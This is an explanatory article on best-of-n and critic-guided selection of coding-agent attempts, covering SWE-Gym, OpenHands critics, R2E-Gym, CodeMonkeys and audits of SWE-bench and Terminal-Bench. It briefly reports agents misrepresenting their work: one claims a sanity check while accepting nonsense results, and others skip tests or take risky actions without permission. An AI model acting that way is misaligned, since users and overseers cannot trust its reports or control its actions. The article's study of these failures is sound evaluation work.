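# Critic-guided search and best-of-n selection for code and agents at inference time

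## Choosing among a model's outputs without retraining it

A language model writes code by repeatedly sampling the next piece of text from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same task can produce different programs, and only one of them may work. Inference-time selection uses this variation. A developer runs the model several times on one task, scores the results with a separate evaluator, and keeps the one with the highest score. "Inference" means running a model after training, so the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

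Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, classify selecting among a model's outputs as "test-time scaling", which uses extra computation on a task and typically leaves no lasting change in the model. They contrast it with "test-time learning", in which a system updates its weights, prompts or memory based on what it encounters in use. The two can overlap, because the scores used to pick an output can later serve as training data.

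### One bug, several attempts

A small bug in Django, a Python web framework, can illustrate the terms. Django checks usernames against a text pattern that used to end in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames with a trailing newline. The human-written fix, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It does so in two places because Django has one validator for ASCII usernames and another for Unicode.

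Suppose a coding agent receives the bug report and a copy of the code. The agent is a language model with tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. The model that generates these actions is called the policy. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its messages, commands, command output and final patch. If we run the policy four times, the first run might repair both validators and the second only the ASCII one. The third might strip the newline from the username before the check, so that Django silently accepts a name it should reject. The fourth might get stuck repeating a search and change nothing.

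A critic is anything that evaluates an attempt, an action or a partial result. The simplest way to use one is best-of-n, which samples n attempts and returns the one that the critic scores highest. Here n is four, and a good critic gives the highest score to the patch that repairs both validators. A weaker critic might score the patch that repairs only the ASCII validator highest. That patch looks tidy and would pass any test that calls only the ASCII validator. A false positive is an incorrect attempt that the critic accepts or that passes the available tests.

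### Where a critic can act

In best-of-n, the critic evaluates attempts after they are complete, so the attempts can run in parallel and the critic can use all the evidence each run produced. However, the system must generate n full trajectories and discards all but one.

A critic can also act at each step. In lookahead, the policy proposes several next commands and the critic chooses one before the system executes it. Related methods keep several partial trajectories and drop those that score badly. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. At every state, the policy draws k candidate actions, critics remove the ones they reject, and pairwise votes choose among the rest. Errors can accumulate over a long run. If each choice goes wrong with probability at most ε and the task takes at most L steps, the whole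 run fails with probability at most L times ε. With a 1% error rate over 40 steps, this guarantees only that the failure probability is no more than 40%. Steps are also harder to judge than finished work. Opening a file, for example, is neither right nor wrong in itself. The paper counts an action as useful only if a correct solution remains reachable after it and is now closer. Its experiments mostly test selection among finished attempts, so the stepwise part is largely theoretical.

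The remaining option is to use a critic between rounds of revision. The critic gives the policy feedback as text, such as "the Unicode validator still accepts a newline", and the policy tries again. This can produce a repair that none of the original attempts contained, which pure selection cannot do. But each attempt depends on the one before, so a wrong critique can make a good attempt worse.

### What a critic can observe

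A trained critic, also called a verifier or reward model, is a model fine-tuned on labelled attempts so that it can predict whether an attempt succeeded. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a typical one for coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. It takes the problem statement, the agent's actions, the output of the agent's commands and the change to the code, and outputs a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of success. The critic doesn't run anything itself, so if the agent never ran the Unicode validator on a name that ends in a newline, the critic has to infer from the code whether the validator still accepts such a name. Because the critic learns what counts as success from its labels, it may also learn to miss whatever the labelling tests missed.

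A judge is a general language model prompted, without further training, to score or compare attempts. It needs no labelled data, and it can compare two patches side by side, which makes it easy to spot when one repairs a single validator and the other repairs two. Because it works from text, it can take execution results into account only if the prompt includes them, and the surrounding code only if the prompt includes that code or the judge has access to the repository.

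Test-based checks run the code against existing tests or new ones that a model writes. They observe real behaviour, which the other two kinds of critic have to judge from text, but only on the inputs that the tests contain. Django's existing tests would normally pass on the unrepaired code, because otherwise its developers would have noticed the bug. Those tests can therefore show that a patch broke something, but not that it fixed the newline. A new test can show the fix if its author understood the report, but a model that writes both the patch and the test may misread the report in the same way both times.

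Tests also fail correct programs. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran known-correct Python solutions through the tests of CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and at least one failed on 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, 11.3% of the tasks had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch between runs.

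### Three scores and a ratio

How much a critic can add depends on how often the attempts include a correct one. The single-attempt score is the share of tasks the policy solves in one try. The oracle score, written pass@n, is the share of tasks on which at least one of n attempts is correct. A perfect critic would achieve this score, so it is the upper limit for any real critic. The selected score, or best@n, is the share of tasks on which the critic's chosen attempt is correct.

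If each attempt at a task independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts will be correct about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7^8). Picking one of the eight at random still succeeds only 30% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. Any improvement from the extra samples, up to 64 percentage points, therefore depends on the critic's ability to pick a correct attempt.

Real benchmarks don't follow this arithmetic, mostly because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average single-attempt score is again 30%, but eight attempts now reach only about 50%, and more attempts can't raise the score above that. Attempts on one task also tend to fail together. They start from the same prompt and weights, so a bug report that is easy to misread will lead to the same mistake in many of them. Branches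 of a search also share their early steps.

Repeated attempts by the same model often fail on the same tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified (a benchmark of 500 real software issues) in a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 67% chance of solving any task, at least one of eight attempts would almost always succeed. Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that eight attempts included a correct patch for only 79.0% of tasks, and 16 attempts for 79.2%.

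They also define a ratio for what a critic makes of the opportunity, which they name oracle-gap recovery. The plainer term here is recovered share:

recovered share = (selected score − single-attempt score) ÷ (oracle score − single-attempt score)

A critic that does no better than a random pick recovers about 0% of the available gain, and a perfect critic recovers 100%. The ratio is negative when the critic tends to prefer incorrect outputs to correct ones. In the GPT-5.4 nano experiment, the selected score was 76.4%, so the critic gained 9.4 of the 12 available percentage points, or 78.3%.

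The share of the available gain that a critic recovers should be read alongside the size of that gain. Pan and colleagues started from a much weaker policy, which scored 20.6% with a single attempt and 42.8% with oracle selection among 16 attempts. Their trained critic reached 32.0%. It recovered only about 51% of the available gain but added 11.4 points, more than the 9.4 points that GPT-5.4 nano's critic added with its higher share.

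A single batch of n attempts per task gives a noisy estimate of the oracle score. Brown and colleagues instead generate a larger number N of attempts per task, count the C correct ones, and compute the probability that a random subset of n includes at least one of them. This is 1 minus the fraction of size-n subsets drawn entirely from the N − C failures. For example, if three of ten attempts are correct, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures, so a random pair includes a correct attempt with probability 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average of this probability over all tasks.

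### Early systems

Programming was an early use of sampling and filtering because a computer can run the candidates. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022), a system for programming competitions, generated very large numbers of programs per problem and discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement. Brown and colleagues note that its performance was still improving at a million samples per problem. *CodeT* (2022) removed the need for ready-made tests by having the same model write both the programs and the tests. It runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and takes its answer from the top-ranked group. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) describes the ranking as favoring groups that contain many programs and pass many of the generated tests. The method treats agreement as a sign of correctness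 because wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways, but this assumption fails when a model makes the same mistake consistently. Two years later, Brown and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling alone. With 250 attempts per task, the share of SWE-bench Lite issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved at least once rose from 15.9% to 56%, against 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. The 56% is an oracle score, because the benchmark's own tests decided which attempts counted, and a developer with a new bug has no such tests. On mathematics problems, where the researchers had to choose answers by majority vote or with a reward model, success levelled off at around 100 samples while the oracle score kept rising. With some critics, more samples can make the chosen output worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

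### SWE-bench Verified and its audit

Much of the evidence on selection for coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks is based on a resolved GitHub issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The policy receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. A patch counts as correct only if it passes two sets of tests hidden from the policy: tests that fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and regression tests that already passed on the old code. In selection experiments, these hidden tests supply the oracle score, and a fair experiment keeps them from the critic too.

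OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per problem, and removed those with faulty tests or vague descriptions. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the remaining tasks, those that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, for example by importing a function whose name the issue never mentions. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

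These percentages apply only to the 138 hard tasks, which OpenAI chose because models failed them, not to the whole benchmark. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Some of the tasks on which GPT-5.4 nano never produced a passing patch probably have tests that reject correct patches, which would partly explain the plateau near 79%.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. One was the Django username bug, for which Gemini 3 Flash produced the description and the new pattern when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent description of the benchmark,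 is now labelled "Flawed".

A score on SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor guide to how well current models write software. It remains useful for comparing critics that choose from the same pool of attempts, because memorised repairs and faulty tests then affect the pool equally for all of them. However, a critic that saw the original repair in training might recognise it among the candidates, and would then seem better at choosing than it would on a new bug.

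SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, had similar problems. Its public part has 731 longer tasks. In OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with human oversight judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human reviewers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults were the opposite of those in the first audit. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the main problem human reviewers most often chose was "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs pass.

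### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests a wider range of work. Agents use a text command line for jobs such as building a Linux kernel from source, configuring a network or analysing data. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a task consists of a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a reference solution, and a set of tests that check the result. An example task from the launch of Terminal-Bench shows why an agent's own assessment is a weak substitute for such tests. The agent had to fit two peaks in a spectrum but overlooked that the file used unusual units. The fit ran without errors but returned nonsense, including negative peak heights, which the agent accepted after announcing a sanity check.

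Terminal-Bench has changed often since it began in May 2025 with 80 tasks. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) replaced these with 89 harder and more carefully checked tasks, partly because some of the old ones were no longer reproducible. One required a download from YouTube, whose bot defences kept changing. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks, of which Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 33.8%, compared with 83.8% of version 2.1. Version 4.0 then removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents a uniform limit of eight hours. A score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number, and a gain from selection means little unless the scores with and without selection come from the same version.

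## Critics trained to rank finished coding attempts: SWE-Gym and OpenHands

Training a critic requires many attempts with known outcomes, which were hard to get for software work in 2024. SWE-bench's training tasks came with human-written fixes that a model could imitate, but without environments for running new patches, so the model's own fixes were hard to check. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks from 11 open-source Python projects, each with its dependencies installed and its tests ready to run. Setting up the environments took about 200 hours of human work. None of the 11 projects appears in SWE-bench, so the critic's training examples don't include the benchmark's own code.

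The team behind OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, followed with two more critics in April 2025 and March 2026. Xingyao Wang, one of SWE-Gym's two lead authors, worked on both. SWE-Gym's critic and the first OpenHands critic learned from test results, while the second learned mainly from what happened to the agent's code in real projects.

### SWE-Gym's critic

Pan and colleagues took their training examples from two groups of attempts, counting an attempt as successful if its final patch passed the task's tests. The first group came from two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and contained 443 successes short enough to use. The second came from the policy whose attempts the critic would later rank, a version of the open 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder that the researchers had fine-tuned on successful attempts by the commercial models. Fine-tuning raised the model's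 single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 20.6%, and running it on SWE-Gym produced another 875 successes.

They added an equal number of randomly chosen failed attempts to each group, for a total of 2,636. Agents failed far more often than they succeeded, so without this balancing, a critic could have been right most of the time by always predicting failure.

The critic is the same Qwen model, fine-tuned for a different job. Given the log of an attempt, it learns to answer YES if the attempt succeeded and NO if it failed. A bare YES can't rank several attempts that all receive it, so Pan and colleagues use the probabilities behind the answer. A language model assigns a log-probability (the natural logarithm of a probability) to every piece of text that could come next. If l_yes and l_no are the log-probabilities of the two answers, the score is:

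score = exp(l_yes) ÷ (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.2 for YES and −1.8 for NO. The probabilities are then about 0.819 and 0.165, which sum to 0.984, so the score is 0.819 ÷ 0.984, or about 0.83. Dividing by the sum excludes the small probability that the model would output something else. Another attempt might score 0.75 and also count as a YES, but best-of-n would return the one that scored 0.83.

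With eight attempts per task, the selected score on SWE-bench Verified was 29.8% and the oracle score was 37.8%. With 16 attempts, they were 32.0% and 42.8%. The extra attempts added a correct patch for another 5% of tasks, but the selected score rose by only 2.2 points, so the gap grew from 8.0 to 10.8 points.

The critic's performance depended heavily on its training examples. When Pan and colleagues trained a critic only on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude, its selected score levelled off at around 22%, barely above the policy's single-attempt score. Training only on the policy's own attempts gave a moderate improvement, and training on both sets did best, at about 27% with eight attempts. This is probably because a critic needs examples of the mistakes its policy makes, and the commercial models made different ones. The researchers also found that updating only a small set of added weights,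 a method called LoRA, worked better than updating the whole model (29.8% against 27.2%). They suggest that the restriction may have kept the critic from fitting its few examples too closely.

The critic's size also mattered. In a second experiment, with an agent that follows a fixed workflow, scores stopped improving after four attempts with a 7-billion-parameter critic but were still improving at eight with a 32-billion-parameter one. With eight attempts, the larger critic raised its policy's score on SWE-bench Lite from 19.7% to 26.3%.

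### The OpenHands critic of April 2025

The first OpenHands critic worked with a much stronger policy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five. The team sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. SWE-Gym had used 0 for the first attempt and 0.5 for the rest, which reduces variety by favouring the model's most likely outputs.

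The critic was again a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, trained on attempts at SWE-Gym tasks, but it had a different training objective. Instead of one answer for the whole attempt, it predicts a value after every action. The target for the last action is 1 if the finished patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Each earlier target is 0.99 times the next one:

r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1)

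In a successful attempt, an action 50 steps before the end therefore has a target of 0.99^50, or about 0.61, while every action in a failed attempt has a target of 0. OpenHands calls this a temporal difference objective and argues that it helps the critic learn which actions contributed to the outcome. However, a decisive edit and a pointless search just before it get almost the same target. The critic can learn the difference only from many attempts, and only if pointless searches are more common in failed ones. Ranking finished attempts doesn't require values for intermediate steps, but the team wanted them for future uses, such as choosing an agent's next action or detecting that a run had gone wrong.

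The 5.8-point gain comes from both the critic and test-based filtering. OpenHands first discarded patches that failed regression tests or tests meant to reproduce the reported bug, then selected the highest-scoring attempt from the rest. The team found its trained critic more effective than prompting an existing model to choose, and expected that, with enough data, such a critic would also work on everyday programming tasks outside SWE-bench.

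### Training on what developers kept

Everyday programming rarely comes with a hidden set of tests. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains that users change their goals partway through, evidence of success is late or missing, and success often depends on whether the work survives review. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, the paper behind the new critic, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic trained only on SWE-Gym could predict such outcomes. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. The SWE-Gym critic had an AUC of 0.45 or 0.48, depending on how they defined success.

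One definition uses pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's developers review before merging them into the code. Whether developers merged a request is easy to find out, but several conversations with an agent may contribute to one request, and a person may have rewritten some of the agent's work before the merge. Wang and colleagues therefore split conversations into segments. A segment starts with a user's message and ends when the agent declares that it has finished. They then define code survival for each segment:

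code survival = lines still present in the final merged change ÷ all lines the segment added or modified

If the agent wrote 40 lines in a segment and a developer replaced ten of them before the merge, code survival is 0.75. For the best-performing version of the critic, only a survival of exactly 1 is a success, so this segment would be a failure. To calculate survival, the researchers had to trace saved changes back to the segment that made them, and they left unclear cases unlabelled. Only 5,349 of 151,837 segments, about 4%, have a survival label.

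Rubric supervision lets the critic also learn from the other 96%. The rubric lists 24 features of a segment. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, for example whether it corrects the agent or asks it to undo something, and two cover technical failures. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the segments without seeing whether the code survived. The critic learns to predict both these labels and success. Its input ends when the agent finishes, so it has to predict the features of the user's next message without seeing that message.

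o3 took about 17 seconds to label each segment, while the trained critic, which has only 4 billion parameters, took about one second. In the experiments, the critic's input was limited to the last 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) of a segment. More than a tenth of the real-world segments are longer, and for those the input may not have included the user's original request. The released version accepts up to 256,000 tokens, although OpenHands trained it on inputs of up to 64,000.

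### Gains on tasks with mixed outcomes

To test selection by the critic, Wang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 four times each on every task in SWE-bench Verified, for eight attempts per task. On 148 of the 500 tasks, some attempts passed and others failed. On those tasks, a randomly chosen attempt passed 57.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the attempt chosen by the critic.

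Leaving out the other 352 tasks is reasonable when comparing critics, because on each of them all eight attempts passed or all eight failed, so no choice could affect the result. But a user can't know in advance which tasks will have mixed outcomes, and the gain across the whole benchmark is much smaller. A gain of 15.9 points on the 148 mixed tasks equals about 4.7 points on all 500. This agrees with a separate comparison, apparently on all 500 tasks, in which the same critic scores 77.8% and random choice 73.2%. On the mixed tasks the oracle score is 100%, so the critic recovered 15.9 of 42.1 available points, or about 38%. The share is the same on the full benchmark, because including tasks that no critic can affect shrinks the actual gain and the possible gain in the same proportion.

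Pooling two models also made the gain larger. With four attempts from Sonnet alone, the critic gained 3.9 points over random choice, and with four from Opus alone, 2.6 points. With four attempts drawn from the pool of both, it gained 14.8 points, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference. Some of the difference may arise because a single model's four attempts differ in outcome on fewer tasks, which gives the critic fewer chances to improve on random choice. The critic may also have partly learned to recognise the stronger model's work. Always submitting an attempt by the stronger model would be a better baseline than random choice for ruling this out. For a developer who runs one model several times, the gains of 2.6 to 3.9 points are more relevant.

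The table shows how the training signal affected the results. Each critic's AUC is based on its own definition of success, so the AUCs for merged requests and code survival aren't directly comparable.

| Training signal | AUC on real-world outcomes | Best@8 on mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym test results only | 0.45–0.48 | 45.6% |
| Merged requests | 0.64 | 57.1% |
| Merged requests and rubrics | 0.58 | 72.1% |
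| Code survival | 0.65 | 63.6% |
| Code survival (exactly 1) and rubrics | 0.69 | 73.8% |
| Code survival (at least 0.5) and rubrics | 0.54 | 72.1% |
| Code survival (predicted as a fraction) and rubrics | 0.51 | 45.6% |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 57.9% |

Rubrics account for most of the improvement in selection. They add 10.2 points to the critic trained on code survival and 15.0 to the one trained on merged pull requests. They also make the critic more reliable across models. Without them, the survival critic did 7.0 points better than random selection on Sonnet's attempts but 8.1 points worse on Opus's.

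The evidence for preferring code survival to merged pull requests as a signal is weaker. Wang and colleagues base their preference on the AUCs of 0.69 and 0.58, but without rubrics the two signals are almost level, at 0.65 and 0.64. When selecting among attempts, the best survival critic beats the best merge critic by 1.7 points, or two or three of the 148 tasks.

The critic trained only on SWE-Gym chose worse than random even on SWE-bench. This is surprising, because both earlier critics learned from SWE-Gym and improved their policies' scores. But the earlier critics were eight times larger, and this one had only 4,238 training examples. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that critics trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts can choose worse as the number of candidates grows, while those trained on more than 20,000 generally improve. All of those critics' labels came from tests,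 so a shortage of examples could explain much of the failure here, and perhaps part of the poor AUC on real-world outcomes. The experiment doesn't separate the amount of data from its source, because the critics trained on real-world segments had far more data, including the same 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts.

### Stopping at the first acceptable attempt

Early stopping avoids generating all n attempts by making them one at a time and accepting the first whose score passes a threshold. This requires a given score to mean roughly the same thing on every task, whereas best-of-n only requires the right order within each task. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and allowed up to eight attempts. On the mixed tasks, early stopping with their best critic gained 17.7 points over random choice and used 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than all eight.

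A low number of attempts means little by itself, since a critic that accepted everything would use exactly one. The case for early stopping therefore depends on the 17.7-point gain, which is hard to interpret. The critic trained only on SWE-Gym was 12.3 points worse than random at picking from eight attempts, yet it gained 12.9 points with early stopping. The version that predicts survival as a fraction shows the same pattern. It is hard to see how scores that tend to rank wrong attempts first could help this much, and Wang and colleagues don't explain it. Some of the gain may come from how the experiment measures early stopping. Rubrics raised the early-stopping gain of the critic trained on merged requests from 13.7 to 18.4 points, but the survival critic gained slightly more without them, 19.1 points, though it needed an average of 1.76 attempts.

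OpenHands has built early stopping into its command-line tool. *Critic*, OpenHands' guide to the feature in its graphical interface, describes the critic as experimental and gives a default threshold of 0.6. Users can also have the agent try to improve work that scores below the threshold, up to three times by default.

### Whether kept code is good code

Code can survive because a hurried reviewer merged the patch without reading it closely. The measure covers only the merged change, so a bug discovered a week later doesn't lower the score. Under the strict label, good code counts as a failure if a colleague renames even one variable before the merge.

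If developers examined agents' work carefully, careless work should survive less often. To test this with the rubric labels, Wang and colleagues compared success rates for attempts with and without each problem. On SWE-bench, attempts that o3 marked as insufficiently tested passed 21 percentage points less often than others. In real projects the difference was 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Incomplete implementations succeeded 21 points less often on SWE-bench and 1 point more often in real projects. Segments with file errors, risky actions taken without permission or unrequested features even had success rates 4 to 6 points higher than the rest.

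This pattern is consistent with developers often merging code without checking it, but it could have other causes. Risky actions may be more common in large tasks to which users are more committed, and later segments may repair the faults of earlier ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak effects to noisy outcome labels and difficulty assigning credit within a long conversation. In real projects, success was still 5 points lower when o3 judged that the agent had misunderstood the request, and 13 points lower when the user asked to remove or revert work. The second difference is almost automatic, because removed lines can't survive.

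A training experiment provides some evidence in favour of code survival. A coding model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4% after fine-tuning on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely. Fine-tuning on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 46.2%, and fine-tuning on segments chosen by the critic gave 47.8%. Segments whose code fully survived therefore seem to be better training material than average ones. But the random set came from all segments, most of which have no code traceable to a pull request, so the benefit could come simply from using segments that led to merged code. A comparison with segments whose code developers mostly rewrote would be more informative.

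Wang and colleagues acknowledge that survival is noisy and write that they use it "for learning signal rather than as ground-truth correctness". That is a fair defence of training on it, but they also evaluate the critic against it, so the AUC of 0.69 measures how well the critic predicts what developers keep. The selection results on SWE-bench avoid this problem because tests decide which attempts are correct. Wang and colleagues also recommend that people review the critic's judgements and treat its score as one signal among several.

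### A critic that explains its verdict

*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) returns to test results as labels, but its critic writes an explanation before giving a verdict. To create training examples, GPT-5.5 compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and described what made the difference. Hu and Chong fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,390 attempts annotated this way. They then used reinforcement learning on roughly 109,000 more attempts, with a reward of +1 when the verdict matched the test result and −1 when it didn't.

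On 43,445 attempts held back from training, the critic's accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after fine-tuning and 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of these attempts had passed their tests, so a critic that always answered "yes" would have matched the fine-tuned model. The final critic recognised 85% of the successful attempts but only 64% of the failed ones. Hu and Chong tested it on one attempt at a time, so the results don't show how well it would choose among several. Accepting more than a third of failed attempts would be a particular problem for early stopping, because a single false positive ends the search.

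## Running tests as well as reading the code: R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys

SWE-Gym's critic ranks patches without running them. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) runs candidate patches against tests that a model wrote for each bug. It measures how well the tests and a trained critic each select patches alone, then combines the two.

The R2E-Gym policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct for 64.4% of the tasks.

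### How R2E-Gym selects

A testing agent, fine-tuned from the same base model, explores the project's code and existing tests, then writes a script of ten new tests meant to reproduce the reported bug and cover variations of it. The system runs every candidate patch against these tests and the project's own regression tests. A patch's test score is the number of generated tests it passes, or 0 if another candidate passes more regression tests.

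The critic is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that works like SWE-Gym's and learned from 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. R2E-Gym keeps only the n patches that the critic scores highest and ranks them by:

combined score = generated tests passed + critic's score

The number of tests passed is a whole number and the critic's score is at most 1, so the critic's score can't outweigh an extra passed test. The score determines which patches are eligible and breaks ties.

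### One wrong test among three

The Django username bug can show how selection by tests goes wrong. Of the four patches from the earlier example, A repairs both validators, B only the ASCII one, C strips the newline first, and D changes nothing. All four pass Django's existing tests. To keep the example small, the testing agent writes only three tests:

- **ASCII test:** the ASCII validator must reject a name that ends in a newline.
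- **Ordinary-name test:** both validators must accept `alice`.
- **Unicode test:** the Unicode validator must accept a name that ends in a newline.

The Unicode test is wrong. The agent thought the report was only about the ASCII validator, so it wrote a test to check that the Unicode validator stayed the same.

| Patch | ASCII test | Ordinary-name test | Unicode test (wrong) | Tests passed | Critic's score | Combined score |
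|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | pass | pass | fail | 2 | 0.85 | 2.85 |
| B | pass | pass | pass | 3 | 0.35 | excluded |
| C | fail | pass | pass | 2 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
| D | fail | pass | pass | 2 | 0.05 | excluded |

Voting by tests picks patch B, because the only correct patch loses a point on the wrong test. But in B's log, the agent opens both validators and edits only one, so suppose the critic gives B a low score. If n is 2, only A and C remain. Each passed two tests, so the critic's score breaks the tie in favour of A.

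This works only because the critic excluded B. If the critic had given B a score of 0.75, B would have stayed in and won with 3.75.

### Where each signal levels off

With 26 attempts, selecting by tests alone reached 43.7% and selecting by the critic alone reached 42.8%, and both had levelled off. Combining the two reached 51.0%. Tests alone recovered 31% of the available 30 points, the critic alone 28%, and the combination 55%.

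More than half of the improvement over the critic alone came from existing regression tests. Adding only those tests raised the score from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding generated tests raised it to 51.0%. The score fell to 49.8% when Jain and colleagues didn't limit the candidates to the critic's top n, and to 48.8% when they used tests from Agentless, an earlier system whose model writes tests without exploring the project.

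Writing more tests can also be a better use of computation than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the score after selection from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. Those runs also usually take less computation.

### Uninformative tests and persuasive logs

To explain why the tests levelled off, Jain and colleagues counted how many of them separate correct patches from incorrect ones. A test counts only if at least one correct patch passes and every incorrect one fails, or the reverse. The ASCII test in the example wouldn't count, because patch B passes it. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests qualified. Most of the tests either passed on the unrepaired code, so they didn't reproduce the bug, or failed on the correct fix, mainly because the test itself contained an error. Many patches therefore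 pass the same number of tests, so the count can't be used to choose between them.

The researchers call a test "toxic" if some incorrect patch passes it and every correct patch fails it, as with the Unicode test above. Toxic tests were rare overall, but for a small group of problems they made up as much as 10% of the tests.

The critic seldom produces ties, but its evidence is less direct. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the patch alone, without the log, the score of the patches it selected fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They concluded that the critic relies heavily on the agent's "thoughts", the comments it writes between commands. They also examined a failed attempt on SymPy, a Python library for algebra, that the critic had judged correct. The passages that most influenced its judgment, measured by the model's attention weights, included the agent's claims that it had handled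 edge cases and that the fix worked.

One example can't show how often this happens. The drop to 37.6% may also come from losing the output of the agent's commands, which is part of the log and can be good evidence that a patch works. A version that apparently kept the log but left out the agent's thoughts still scored 41.4%, so the thoughts may account for only 1.4 points of the 5.2-point drop.

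### CodeMonkeys: a vote, then a final comparison

Some of the *Large Language Monkeys* researchers later built *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, January 2025), a system that has to choose a patch without the benchmark's own tests. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, a cheaper model first read the project's files to find the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made ten attempts at the task, each producing a patch and a test script.

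The model begins each attempt by writing the script, which should report whether the bug is present. It runs the script on the unrepaired code and revises it until satisfied. It then writes a patch, runs the script with and without the patch, and revises either of them. It is important that the model can still change the script at this stage, because a script developed only on broken code might report a failure even when the patch fixes the bug.

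The system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches and keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts, preferring shorter patches in a tie. In a final selection trajectory, the model writes a new test to tell these three apart, sees the results for each patch and for the original code, and either writes another test or chooses a patch. In the Django example, if patch A is among the three, the model could test the Unicode validator with a name that ends in a newline and find that only A rejects it.

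| Selection method | Score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 0% |
| Model chooses among all ten, without running code | 52.0% | 26% |
| Voting with tests | 53.0% | 30% |
| Model chooses among the top three, without running code | 55.6% | 41% |
| Selection trajectory with the top three | 57.4% | 48% |
| Oracle selection | 69.8% | 100% |

In CodeMonkeys, as in R2E-Gym, tests and a model that reads the patches did about equally well alone and better together. R2E-Gym uses its critic to narrow the field and then chooses mostly by test results, while CodeMonkeys narrows the field with tests and then has the model choose. The CodeMonkeys model can also correct a bad vote by writing a better test, which R2E-Gym's critic can't do. CodeMonkeys doesn't use the projects' regression tests, which Ehrlich and colleagues name as a missed source of evidence.

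The whole run cost about $2,300, or $4.58 per task. The final selection trajectories accounted for only $132 of this, but they depend on the earlier test scripts, which cost another $440 to draft. The policy also used those scripts to debug its patches, so the $440 wasn't spent on selection alone.

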